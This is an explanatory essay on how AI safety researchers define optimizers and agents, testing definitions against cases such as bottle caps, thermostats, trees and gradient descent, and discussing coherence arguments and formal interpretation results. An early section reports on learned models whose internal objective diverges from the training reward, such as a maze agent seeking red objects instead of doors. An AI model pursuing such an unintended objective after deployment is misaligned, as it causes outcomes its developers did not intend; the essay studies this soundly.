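# When definitions of optimizing systems classify nearly everything as an optimizer

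## What a definition of an optimizer is for

In AI safety research, an optimizer is a thing that pushes outcomes toward some goal. A chess program pushes games toward checkmate, a person saving for a house pushes a bank balance up, and the training procedure behind a neural network pushes the network's error down. This loose idea has proved hard to define exactly, and according to *Defining optimization*, a page by the research group Dovetail, no formal definition is generally accepted yet.

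Many definitions of an optimizer include things that hardly anyone would call optimizers. Under one such definition, a system optimizes for an outcome if it makes that outcome far likelier than it would otherwise be. A chess program qualifies, because the wins would disappear if its moves were replaced with random ones. By the same definition, a bottle cap optimizes for water in the bottle, because without the cap the water would sooner or later evaporate or spill. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, made the cap a standard objection, and credits the example to a colleague, Abram Demski. Some definitions even count stones as optimizers. How much this matters depends on what the definition is for.

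### A controller with a metric of its own

Filan would like to be able to inspect an algorithm and tell whether it optimizes before anyone runs it. For example, an engineer might use deep reinforcement learning, which adjusts a neural network to earn more reward, to find a controller, a network that takes in an observation and returns an action. The engineer knows that the training procedure is an optimizer, but doesn't know that the resulting controller is one too and selects actions by how well they score on some metric. Nothing looks wrong so far because that metric has closely matched the reward. Once the controller is deployed, the two can diverge, and the controller may then cause outcomes nobody intended.

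*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example in which an agent learns to navigate mazes where every door happens to be red. The reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. A different objective, 1 for reaching something red and 0 otherwise, gives exactly the same scores throughout training. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, an agent that learned the red objective will navigate just as competently as before, but to the red objects instead of the doors. Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" for a learned model that is itself an optimizer, and "inner alignment" for the problem of matching its objective to the training objective.

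In 2019 this was speculation, but there is now a small real case. Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Researchers had trained a network to play it with model-free reinforcement learning, without building in a planner or a model of what each move does. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presented the first mechanistic evidence that such an agent had learned to plan anyway. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then explained much of how the planning works. Certain channels inside the network, each a grid of numbers laid over the game board, hold the future moves of the boxes and the player. The network extends these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and prunes the ones that run into walls. When the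 researchers wiped the stored contents of the 59 channels that hold the plan, the solve rate dropped by 57.6%. Wiping the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%, and wiping a random 37 of the plan channels lowered it by 41.3%.

The learned objective also differs from the reward, though harmlessly. The agent lost 0.1 reward per step in training, but the values inside its plan don't include path length, and the network tends to take shorter paths only because they connect to the target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues still conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist, while calling it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal. Their analysis also falls some way short of the check Filan had in mind, because they inspected every channel of a small network by hand and already knew from earlier work to look for planning.

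### The terms

A *state* is a full description of a system at one moment, and the *state space* is the set of all states it could be in. For the bottle, a state might list the position of every water molecule. Dovetail's *Optimization* describes optimization as steering the future into a smaller region of the state space. This is a good first approximation, but it also counts the bottle cap as an optimizer.

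A *policy* is a rule for producing outputs from what has happened so far. In the notation of Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, the history at step t is

h_t = (x_1, a_1, …, a_{t−1}, x_t),

where the x's are observations and the a's are actions, and the policy π(a | h) gives the probability of each next action a after history h. A thermostat's policy is short: heat on if the last reading was below the set point, otherwise off. A stone has a policy too, if someone insists on calling "stay put" its output.

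A *utility function* u assigns a number to each outcome, or to each whole course of events, with higher numbers for those that better meet the goal. When chance plays a part, we compare policies by expected utility, the average of u weighted by probability. Suppose u is the number of hours per day that a room stays between 19 and 21 degrees. A thermostat that keeps it in that range for 20 hours on half of all days and 10 hours on the other half has an expected utility of 15. The mathematics doesn't limit which function we may choose, and this causes many of the problems with definitions of optimizers.

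*Description length* is the number of bits needed to specify something in a fixed language. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so picking one item out of eight takes three bits. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a very short description in any ordinary programming language, while the record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the record itself. Researchers also use bits to measure how improbable an outcome is, so that an outcome with probability 1/1,024 counts as 10 bits. The two measures can differ greatly, since a million heads in a row has a million bits of improbability but a very short description.

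The philosopher Daniel Dennett supplied another pair of terms, the *intentional stance* and the *physical stance*. His *Intentional Systems* (1971) examined systems whose behavior people can sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. Someone taking the intentional stance assumes the system is rational, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expects it to act accordingly. Taking the physical stance means predicting from what the system is made of and the laws it obeys. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* gives the example of a rock sliding down a slope, which can be predicted from gravity and friction alone. Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance* points out that predicting a chess computer this way would be possible in principle but would take a prodigious amount of calculation. It is much easier to assume that the computer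 is trying to win. Dennett also described a design stance between these two, which someone takes when they predict what a clock will do from what its maker built it to do.

Definitions of an optimizer also differ in what kind of evidence they admit. A *behavioral definition* considers only what a system does or would do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) deliberately uses one, defining agency as observable behavior that keeps steering outcomes toward a target despite obstacles. A chess AI that reliably reaches checkmate against any opponent has agency under this definition, however it works internally. A *mechanistic definition* considers the process that produces the behavior, such as whether the system searches among options. Only a mechanistic definition can classify two programs differently when they give the same output for every possible input.

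Behavioral and mechanistic definitions both face objections. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that inferring agency from outward behavior alone is circular, because it treats behavior as the marker of agency when behavior was meant to be evidence for it, and that a good mimic would pass as an agent. Applying a mechanistic definition requires knowing how to interpret the mechanism, and that knowledge is still limited for large neural networks.

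A definition *overgenerates* when it counts things as optimizers that should not count, like the cap, and *undergenerates* when it leaves out things that should count. Either error is easy to avoid if the other doesn't matter. For example, a definition that nothing satisfies never overgenerates.

### Optimizers, agents and goal-directed systems

These words overlap, and authors draw the lines between them in different places. For example, almost every author classifies a tree differently.

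In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint describes three nested categories. The widest contains AI systems of every kind, including a network that only recognizes faces. The next contains optimizing systems, Flint's term for whole systems that tend toward a small set of states despite disturbances. The narrowest contains goal-directed agents, such as a robot whose goal is to move a ball to a certain place. Flint counts a tree as an optimizing system, since it keeps growing toward full size after losing a branch, but not as a goal-directed agent. The nesting is a little loose, since a tree is not an AI system. Flint avoids the word "optimizer" for such cases because it suggests that one part of the system optimizes the rest, and a tree has no such part.

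Hubinger and colleagues keep the word "optimizer" but reserve it for systems that run an internal search. On their account, most plants are products of optimization but not optimizers, because they only carry out heuristics that evolution selected beforehand.

*A Matter of Time* (2026) takes a biological approach and describes goal-directedness as the tendency of a self-maintaining organization to maintain or restore the conditions it needs to survive. A tree plausibly does this, but the paper holds that agency in the strong sense also requires an ability to anticipate that comes from within the system. On this account, a thermostat probably has no goal of its own, since the goal came from its designer. Levine, by contrast, puts the thermostat at the bottom of a scale of agency that runs up through chess engines to humans.

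Computer scientists who write about AI agents usually mean something narrower. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) defines agency as persistent, goal-directed computation that generates its courses of action as it goes, with bounded resources, in an incompletely specified environment that includes humans. A chess engine, the model case for *The AI Risk Spectrum*, is goal-directed but would seem to fail this definition because its board is fully specified.

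Much of this is a disagreement about words, and it does little harm as long as each author's meaning is clear. In the loosest usage, an *optimizer* is anything that someone says pushes outcomes toward a goal, and what really qualifies is the open question. An *agent* is an optimizer that can be distinguished from its environment, takes in observations, and chooses actions. *Goal-directedness* is a property of behavior that comes in degrees. The disagreement does harm when someone proves a result about optimizers in one sense and applies it to optimizers in another.

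### Sorting, measuring and warning

The simplest use of a definition is to sort cases. Filan's engineer has a controller and needs to know whether it is an optimizer. Dovetail cautions that a formal definition may settle this in principle but not in practice, so one also needs workable methods, perhaps approximate ones. A definition that classifies every controller as an optimizer cannot sort them, and the engineer learns nothing about a particular controller by applying it.

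A definition can instead treat optimization as a matter of degree. Flint describes a series of systems ranging from a ball rolling into a valley to a robot that carries the ball down past any barrier. Each system copes with more kinds of disturbance than the last. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) base a measure on Dennett's idea that ascribing goals to a system is justified when doing so helps predict its behavior. In their simplest example, a mouse that always moves toward the cheese scores 0.69, one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores 0.

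Treating optimization as a matter of degree solves the bottle cap problem only if a bottle cap scores close to zero. If the measure is how much more likely the system makes the outcome, a good cap scores higher than a mediocre chess program, because it raises the chance that the water will still be there next year from almost zero to almost one.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such number is objective. A mouse might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese at all, or just an end to its hunger. These are different goals, and observers have to pick one before they can measure anything. In their view, the score indicates only how well a formal model fits the system. That seems right, but the score still has a more modest use in comparing two systems against the same stated goal.

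The most demanding use of a definition is to support a claim about danger. Dovetail wants a definition because it thinks the danger of powerful AI comes from the AI's ability to strongly optimize its environment. That argument needs at least two premises: that training will produce optimizers, and that optimizers of that kind are dangerous. "Optimizer" has to mean the same thing in both. If the definition is loose enough to include bottle caps, the first premise is trivially true and the second is false.

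Evan Hubinger made a related case for mechanistic definitions in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast that Filan hosts. Hubinger wanted to ask how likely training is to produce an optimizer, and found this hard to answer without knowing what an optimizer looks like inside. Filan objected that gradient descent, the usual training method, selects mostly on behavior, so behavior might be what researchers can best predict. Hubinger agreed that it selects this way, but replied that two models can behave identically in training and differently afterwards. The difference between them is internal, and so is whatever makes training favor one over the other. This is a strong reply if the question concerns new situations, as it does for Filan's engineer. It is weaker against behavioral definitions that also cover what a system *would* do in situations it hasn't met, although testing those situations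 is then a separate problem.

Even a perfect definition would supply only part of the argument. Dovetail notes that not all optimization is dangerous, and that agents seem especially dangerous. *The AI Risk Spectrum* likewise holds that agency isn't inherently risky but becomes risky when combined with other capabilities, such as deception.

A definition can also serve one of these purposes and fail another. Dovetail tends to accept that a ball rolling into a valley is an optimizer and to treat agents as the interesting subclass. A definition that broad may be acceptable for a general theory of optimization, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to deploy a controller.

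The first step is to decide what the definition is for, and the second is to choose cases to test it on. It is best to write down which cases should count as optimizers before looking at any formula, because it is easy to adjust the verdicts afterwards to fit. *Comparison of terms related to agency*, a wiki page, lists cases to start from, including humans, natural selection, a bottle cap, a thermostat, a plant, the targeting system of a rocket and a network that recognizes handwritten digits. The next step is to apply the definition literally to each case and note where it gives the wrong verdict. The repaired definition then needs to be tested on the whole list again, including the cases it got right the first time, because a condition that excludes the bottle cap may well exclude the thermostat too.

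## The test cases and the verdicts a definition should give

People who write about optimizers keep using the same dozen or so examples. They agree on how to classify most of them, and misclassifying one of those counts against a definition. They disagree about the thermostat, the ball in a valley and the tree.

### Cases that should fail

Newton's laws directly predict the path of a falling stone, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola rather than some other path. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) make this point in *Agents and Devices*, using an example from Dennett.

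Chemical bonds keep a rock on a beach intact, but according to *The ground of optimization*, the rock has no tendency to move from a wide range of states into a narrow one.

Another rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) calls it accidentally optimal for reducing the flow of water. Blocking the pipe had nothing to do with how the rock got its size, and the rock wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

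A bottle cap blocks an opening, like the rock in the pipe, but somebody designed it to. A definition should still not count the cap as an optimizer, because the designer did the optimizing and the cap is just a rigid object. Both cases are worth testing because a definition that requires a purposeful origin excludes the rock but still admits the cap.

Filan's other well-known case is the liver. A person whose liver stopped working would soon stop earning money, so some definitions imply that the liver optimizes for its owner's bank balance. Filan finds this absurd. Flint also thinks something has gone wrong, but doesn't say whether the liver is an optimizer. Flint argues that the person and the surrounding economy together form an optimizing system, and that asking which organ does the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. A definition can be consistent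 with either view, as long as it doesn't classify the liver as an optimizer of the bank balance. The liver is a harder test than the cap because a definition can't exclude it for being too simple.

Flint describes two more systems that should not count as optimizers. If someone nudges a satellite, it moves into a new orbit and does not tend to return to the old one. (Flint later gives a satellite as an example of a limit cycle, a loop that a system settles into, but this seems to be a slip, because such a system would return to its loop after a nudge.) If someone moves one of the billiard balls rolling around a table, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement. But the billiard verdict depends on what we treat as the outcome. The balls all end up at rest however anyone moves them, so a definition that accepts "every ball at rest" as a target will count the billiard table as an optimizer.

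The last case is the empty board in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each live or dead and that change in steps by a fixed rule. McCarthy (1979) gives the rule in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*: a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbors are live, and a live cell survives if two or three are. An empty board therefore stays empty. If someone switches on one or two cells, those cells die at the next step and the board is empty again. The board seems to recover from a disturbance even though nothing on it does the recovering. Any finite pattern likewise survives a stray cell far away from it, so a definition that counts the empty board as an optimizer for this reason also counts every finite pattern as one.

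### Cases that should pass

A person is the least disputed test case. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, holds that nobody can deny that humans are agents, while researchers disagree even about bacteria. Kenton and colleagues also treat humans as the prototypical agent. People usually change what they do when they learn that their actions will have different effects, and they are easy to inform because they understand language.

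Flint's robot, which gets a ball to the bottom of a valley despite barriers, should pass too.

One purely computational case is Flint's gradient descent program, which finds the square root of 2 by minimizing (x² − 2)². It starts at x = 1 and repeatedly subtracts 0.001 times the slope, which is 4x(x² − 2). If someone overwrites x in the middle of a run, the program continues from the new value and still arrives at 1.41421. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if a variable were changed this way.

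With this step size, the program reliably recovers from positive values of x up to a little under 16, although Flint describes it as recovering from any number. If someone changes x to −1, the program converges to −1.41421 instead. At x = 25, each step overshoots by more than the last, and the values grow without limit. The program should still count as an optimizer, since people also have limits to what they can recover from.

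The policy network of the go program AlphaGo proposes moves directly from the board position. Orseau and colleagues point out that it plays at a high level even without the tree search AlphaGo uses to look ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of seemingly arbitrary weights, while the description "it wants to win at go" is very short.

The trained game-playing network is the least certain of the cases that should count as optimizers. Kenton and colleagues hold that a trained policy generally isn't an agent, because its weights are frozen and it won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects. They count the training process as the agent instead. A definition that requires internal search, like that of Hubinger and colleagues, would presumably exclude the network too. But the network belongs on the list for anyone who cares what a system will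 do once deployed, because an opponent who expects it to play to win will do much better than one who expects nothing in particular.

### The thermostat

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", made an early case for ascribing beliefs and a goal to a thermostat. His thermostat turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the set temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves it alone. McCarthy ascribes three possible beliefs to it (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on.

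McCarthy concedes that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and that the claim that it has them is partly a provocation. But he sees modest benefits. The same beliefs can be ascribed to thermostats that measure temperature in different ways. Ascribing beliefs can also help with repairs. If the wires to the furnace have come loose, it is useful to distinguish a thermostat that "knows" the room is cold from one that doesn't.

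In a 1983 passage reproduced in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), the philosopher John Searle ridicules the idea that thermostats have beliefs, calling it an all-time favorite among exaggerated claims made for the computer. He mocks the idea more than he argues against it. Someone could agree with him and still call the thermostat an optimizer, because it keeps pushing the room toward a set temperature whether or not it believes anything.

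Wooldridge's *Intelligent Agents* counts a thermostat as an agent without mentioning beliefs. It defines an agent as a computer system that is situated in some environment and can act autonomously there to meet its design objectives, and it says that any control system can be viewed as an agent. The thermostat has a sensor, two actions and two rules: turn the heating on if the room is too cold, and turn it off if the temperature is OK. It can also fail, for instance if someone has left the door open.

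Wooldridge acknowledges that we don't usually think of thermostats as agents. The term "intelligent agent" is reserved for systems that respond to changes, take the initiative and interact with other agents. The lecture slides *COMP310 Chapter2* (Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne, 2013) list the thermostat under "Simple (Uninteresting) Agents" because its decision making is trivial.

Kenton and colleagues give a more specific reason not to count the thermostat as an agent. If someone modified the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was too cold, making the room even colder. The thermostat isn't an agent on their account because it doesn't adapt to the new effect of its action. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

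*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) instead requires that an agent's goals adapt to the environment and that the agent pursue them through planning in several steps. A plain thermostat would fail both requirements, but Bent counts an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner as an agent.

Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case. "If the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting", so neither description has a clear advantage. They note that Dennett considered the thermostat the simplest artifact that can sustain the intentional stance.

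The computer scientist Yoav Shoham observed that we can coherently treat a light switch as a very cooperative agent. It transmits current whenever it believes that we want current, and we tell it what we want by flicking it. Wooldridge and Jennings quote this in their survey *Intelligent Agents* (1995) and agree that it is consistent with everything the switch does, but they think most adults would find it absurd. Shoham explains that the description "does not buy us anything", because we already have a simpler mechanical one.

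Calling a thermostat an optimizer is questionable, though less so than calling a lamp switch one. The thermostat measures the temperature it affects, so it can correct for an open window or a sunny afternoon, whereas the switch doesn't detect whether the lamp is lit. A definition can reasonably include or exclude the thermostat, but it should exclude the switch.

### The ball and the tree

Flint counts a ball in a valley as an optimizing system, though a weak one. The ball still reaches the bottom if someone changes its position or speed on the way down, but not if someone reshapes it into a cube.

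But gravity also explains the falling stone, which should not count as an optimizer, and a stone dropped into a bowl-shaped hollow is both cases at once. A definition could admit the ball and reject the stone on the grounds that the valley brings the ball to the same lowest point from many starting places, while a stone over flat ground lands wherever it is dropped. But that difference comes from the shape of the ground, and it would be odd if this alone turned a stone into an optimizer. The verdict on the ball is therefore best left open until the purpose of the definition is clear.

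The tree is a much stronger candidate for an optimizing system. Flint imagines one in a sealed cube of soil and air, 100 meters on each side. It grows toward its maximum size whether it starts as a seed or a sapling, and it can sprout a new trunk if it is cut down at the base. Flint knows of no artificial system that can gather and use resources so flexibly, or recover from so much damage.

Flint considers natural selection and DNA as candidates for what does the optimizing in a tree, and rejects both. Natural selection explains how the tree came to exist, but it doesn't drive an individual tree's growth. DNA is a more plausible candidate, but it does nothing without the machinery of the cells, and altering it in a few cells is unlikely to change how the tree grows.

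Biehl counts all living organisms as agents, including trees, but notes that other authors exclude even bacteria on the grounds that bacteria can't represent anything. Hubinger and colleagues exclude most plants because they don't search. Whether a definition includes trees should depend on its purpose. An engineer who wants to know whether a controller has its own metric can safely exclude them, but a general theory of how systems reach goals would miss something important if it did.

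### What a counterexample proves

A single wrong verdict is enough to refute a definition if we are more confident that the verdict is wrong than that the definition is right. We are that confident about the person and the rock on the beach but not about the thermostat, so "this definition admits thermostats" is a weak objection by itself. Biehl makes the related point that a final definition of agents should correctly predict when agents will appear in a system, and that researchers can only check such predictions against agents that almost everyone recognizes.

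One response to an unwelcome verdict is to reject the definition that gives it, as Filan does with definitions that count the bottle cap and the liver as optimizers. This is the right response when the definition has to sort dangerous controllers from harmless ones.

Another response is to accept that such systems count as optimizers. Dovetail does this for the ball in the valley and for any other system with an attractor, which is a set of states that the system settles into. *Defining optimization* grants that people care about optimization because it is unusual, surprising or impressive, and that a very simple attractor is none of these. Some writers go further and deliberately choose a notion wide enough to include the bottle cap, so that they can study AI systems, organizations and simple tools together.

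If we accept such systems as optimizers, we have to draw the important distinctions within that category. A review published with *The ground of optimization* objects that if we think about AI danger as "optimization risk", we also have to include pandemics, because bacteria optimize for infection, and runaway global warming, because it optimizes for higher temperatures. These risks need very different solutions. The reviewer proposes that agency is optimization plus learning, meaning that an agent can steer many possible worlds toward its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in.

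The remaining response is to replace yes and no with a degree. Flint does this with the ball and the robot, and also with the universe, which drifts toward maximum disorder. Flint first concludes that the universe doesn't qualify, then adds that it may be more accurate to call it an extremely weak optimizing system. The risk is that we could answer every awkward case with "extremely weak". To prevent this, we can write down how we expect the cases to rank, as well as the verdicts we expect. For example, a ball with a robot should score higher than a ball alone, and a person should score higher than that person's liver. A measure that reverses either pair fails as badly as a yes-or-no definition that counts a rock as an optimizer.

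Bent combines a threshold with degrees, motivated by the view that the word "agent" has become too diluted to be useful. Bent compares two papers from a prominent AI conference, one in which the agents are language models linked in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and another in which they learn tasks such as hide and seek through reinforcement learning. Companies also define the word differently, and Bent worries that this makes benchmarks hard to compare and leads policymakers to rely on incomplete definitions. Wooldridge and Jennings had already warned in 1995 that "agent" might become a "noise" term.

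Bent requires an agent to have a measurable effect on its environment, goal-directed behavior, and a memory of the environment's state that persists between interactions. Bent then assigns qualifying systems a level on each of five scales: interaction with the environment, complexity of goals, coherence over time, learning, and autonomy. The requirements exclude every rock on the list. They would also exclude AlphaGo's policy network, which is purely reactive, and the square-root program, whose target is fixed. Those exclusions may be acceptable because Bent defines only "agent", but a definition of "optimizer" with the same requirements would leave out two of the four cases that should pass.

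## Checking whether any behavior can be given a goal it maximizes

The most permissive behavioral definition counts a system as an optimizer if its behavior maximizes some utility function. Every test case passes, including the rocks, because we can choose the utility function after seeing the behavior.

Suppose a machine prints three binary digits. It could print any of eight sequences, from 000 to 111, and it prints 101. After seeing the output, we assign a utility of 1 to 101 and 0 to the other seven sequences, so the machine has reached the highest possible utility. If it had printed 010, we would have assigned the 1 to 010 instead.

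Many other goals fit too. If utilities can only be 0 or 1, there are 256 ways to assign them to the eight sequences, and 101 is at least as good as every alternative in 129 of them. The same count holds for every other sequence, so we can't infer anything about what the machine printed from knowing only that it maximizes one of the 256 functions.

The construction also works for a system that responds to inputs. Take any policy that gives one definite output after each history, and define

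u(h, a) = 1 if the policy outputs a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy earns 1 at every step, the most any policy could earn. This gives a goal to a thermostat, but also to a thermostat wired backwards.

*Defining optimization* lists this problem among its difficult cases. Dovetail doesn't consider it a serious challenge but expects a good definition to resolve it. That takes some care, because the claim "this system maximizes some utility function" can be trivial for three reasons.

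### Three sources of triviality

An *after-the-fact goal* is one that we read off the behavior, as with the machine that printed 101.

A *constant goal* gives every outcome the same utility. If all eight sequences have utility 0, then 101 is optimal, and so are the other seven. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) credits this point to Russell (1998) and to Ng and Russell (2000), who studied how to infer an agent's reward function from its behavior. A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any system whose outputs we interpret as decisions.

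A goal can also have the same value for every outcome the system can bring about. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. Every path is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random can't be distinguished from one that pursues cheese optimally.

A system with only one possible output maximizes every utility function, including sensible ones, because it couldn't have done anything else. Rajcic and Søgaard's example is a stone that cannot move in any direction.

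Requiring the behavior to be the only optimal one excludes only some of the trivial cases. It excludes the constant goal if the system has at least two possible behaviors, because they all tie. It doesn't exclude the after-the-fact goal, which we designed to have only one optimal behavior. The stone also meets the requirement, because it has only one possible behavior.

It also helps to judge the whole policy rather than a single run. Suppose a machine tosses a coin for each of three binary digits and happens to print 101. A goal chosen afterward that assigns 1 to 101 and 0 to every other sequence makes this output optimal. But the machine's policy has an expected utility of 1/8 under that goal, while a policy of always printing 101 has an expected utility of 1. The coin-tossing policy maximizes only goals that value all eight sequences equally. It can print any of the eight, so if one were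 worth less than the best, the policy's expected utility would fall below the maximum.

### Coherence without goal-directedness

The after-the-fact goal became important in AI safety because of *coherence arguments*, which are meant to show that a rational agent must act as if it maximizes expected utility. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) discusses a traveler who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco, ending up back at the start and $150 poorer. A highly capable AI would presumably avoid such obvious waste, so we should expect it to look like an expected utility maximizer. Some people then concluded that it would also pursue goals in the worrying sense.

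Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to that last step in 2018. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his objection from two premises, that any behavior maximizes some utility function and that not all behavior is goal-directed. A system can therefore maximize a utility function without being goal-directed. For example, a robot that only twitches maximizes a utility function that rewards each twitch when it occurs, but the robot isn't trying to achieve anything.

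The argument leaves open whether advanced AI will be goal-directed. It shows that coherence can't settle the question without another premise, such as that developers will train AI systems to achieve outcomes. The *Comment* accepts the argument as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behavior. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, likewise disagrees with Shah, arguing that coherence arguments still give a reason to expect movement toward goal-directedness. She describes goal-directedness as consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely.

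Grace may be right about where AI systems are heading, but that doesn't support the permissive definition. If "goal-directed" meant "maximizes some utility function", every system would already be goal-directed, so none could become so. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also concedes Shah's point that coherence is consistent with any history of behavior.

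### Every system has an interpretation

So far, we have assumed that the observer knows only what a system did. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) show in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that also knowing what the system would do in every other situation isn't enough to recognize the real optimizers.

They describe a system's outward behavior as a *transducer*. A transducer produces an output, possibly at random, then receives an input and becomes another transducer, which may behave differently depending on that output and input. The transducer specifies how the system would respond to every possible series of inputs, but not how the system works inside.

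A *teleo-environment* is a transducer that takes in the system's actions and returns sensor readings. At each step it also produces a signal of success or no success, which the system never sees. A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy has a higher probability of at least one success. The teleo-environment represents both the goal attributed to the system and the beliefs attributed to it about its surroundings. It doesn't have to resemble the system's real surroundings.

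The first result is that every system is optimal for some teleo-environment. In an environment where success never occurs, every policy has a success probability of 0, so every policy is optimal, just as it is under a constant goal.

The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), proves the stronger result that a policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that it never chooses its outputs at random. For any deterministic policy, McGregor and colleagues construct an environment that returns random sensor readings and signals success with probability 3/4 at each step. If the system ever deviates from the policy, it enters a "doom" environment in which success never occurs. A system that follows the policy forever is certain to succeed eventually. One that deviates at its first output gets one chance and fails with probability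 1/4, while one that first deviates at its third output gets three chances and fails with probability 1/64.

The random elements are necessary. If success were ever guaranteed, the system could do anything afterwards without lowering its score, so the policy would no longer be the only best one. Likewise, if some sensor reading never occurred, the system's response to that reading would make no difference to its score.

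A policy that uses randomness is a mixture of other policies, so its chance of success is a weighted average of theirs. At least one of those policies does at least as well as the average, so the random policy can't be the only best one.

Among deterministic systems, every pattern of behavior is the unique best way to pursue some goal. McGregor and colleagues call this a no-go theorem in a sense, because it means that agents don't behave in a special way that would let us detect them, as Orseau and colleagues try to do. They admit that the theorem isn't mathematically surprising and that their framework doesn't yet provide a way to judge which interpretations are better or more natural. They doubt that it would often be useful to explain a real agent's behavior by saying that it believes any other behavior would leave it no hope of success.

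Requiring the attributed beliefs to change sensibly over time doesn't exclude these interpretations either. If a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, then after any possible series of actions and readings, the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated version of that environment. The update follows Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, except that the system updates as if it had not succeeded yet, because its remaining actions matter only in that case.

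The link between determinism and unique optimality depends on which rival policies we allow. McGregor and colleagues adapt a classic puzzle about a driver who needs to take the second exit from a motorway but has no memory and can't tell the exits apart. Always turning off and always driving on both fail. A driver who turns off with probability p at each exit succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 at p = 1/2. Tossing a fair coin at each exit is therefore uniquely optimal among drivers without memory, although a driver with memory would succeed every time. In the extreme case, if a stone has only one possible action, it has only one policy, and that policy is uniquely optimal for every teleo-environment.

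### Looking at internal states

If a system's outward behavior fits too many goals, we could also require the goal to fit the system's internal states. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) proposes such a test. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which an agent collects rewards that depend on a hidden state, which it must infer from its observations.

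In this test, an interpreter assigns each internal state of the system a belief about the hidden state. Whenever an input moves the system to a new internal state, the belief assigned to that state must be the one Bayes's rule gives. The system's output must also be the best action given its current belief.

In Biehl and Virgo's example, the machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that the hidden state is 1 rather than 2. Suppose the number is 0 and the machine receives input 1. Under the model, the next hidden state is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and input 1 has a probability of 1/5 if that state is 1 and 3/5 if it is 2. Bayes's rule therefore gives hidden state 1 a probability of (1/5) / (1/5 + 3/5) = 1/4, and the machine's number does move to 1/4.

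This test is stricter than fitting a goal to a list of outputs, but any deterministic machine with finitely many possible inputs can still pass it with a goal chosen after the fact. We can define the hidden state as an imaginary copy of the machine's internal state, and give the machine beliefs that always assign probability 1 to the true state. We then set the reward to 1 whenever the machine gives the output it would in fact give in that state, and 0 otherwise. The beliefs update correctly and every output is optimal, so the machine passes.

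Biehl and Virgo don't claim to exclude such cases. They use "agent" for a system together with an interpretation of it, and require only that the beliefs and goals be consistent, not that the beliefs be correct. The hidden state and the rewards need only exist mathematically. Even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which it influences a hidden state.

The *free energy principle* ties beliefs more closely to the real world. This body of theory, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, interprets a system's internal states as encoding approximate beliefs about the states outside it. Most of its applications are in neuroscience, but according to McGregor and colleagues, its proponents have talked about assigning mental states to nonliving systems since the earliest papers. They usually look for one privileged belief state for each system, related to the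 environment the system is in or typically occupies.

Deriving a system's model from its real environment makes it harder to invent a convenient environment after seeing the behavior. However, Biehl and Virgo object that a model derived this way can't differ from the real environment. They want to allow for an agent that reasons consistently from a wrong model, like a mouse that searches the wrong corner for cheese. Deriving the model this way also doesn't prevent a theory from counting too many systems as optimizers. If a theory assigns beliefs to nonliving systems in general, then its assigning beliefs to a particular system is little evidence that the system is an optimizer.

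### Restricting goals to outcomes

The circular traveler seems irrational because we assume the traveler cares about places and money. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* makes this assumption explicit by distinguishing goals over *world-trajectories*, which are entire courses of events, from goals over *world-states*, which are snapshots of the world at one moment. If the goal can be over trajectories, the traveler may simply like going around in circles. But if only the city and the money count, and more money is better, the traveler has to value San Jose above San Francisco, Berkeley above San Jose, and San Francisco above Berkeley. No assignment of numbers can satisfy all three preferences.

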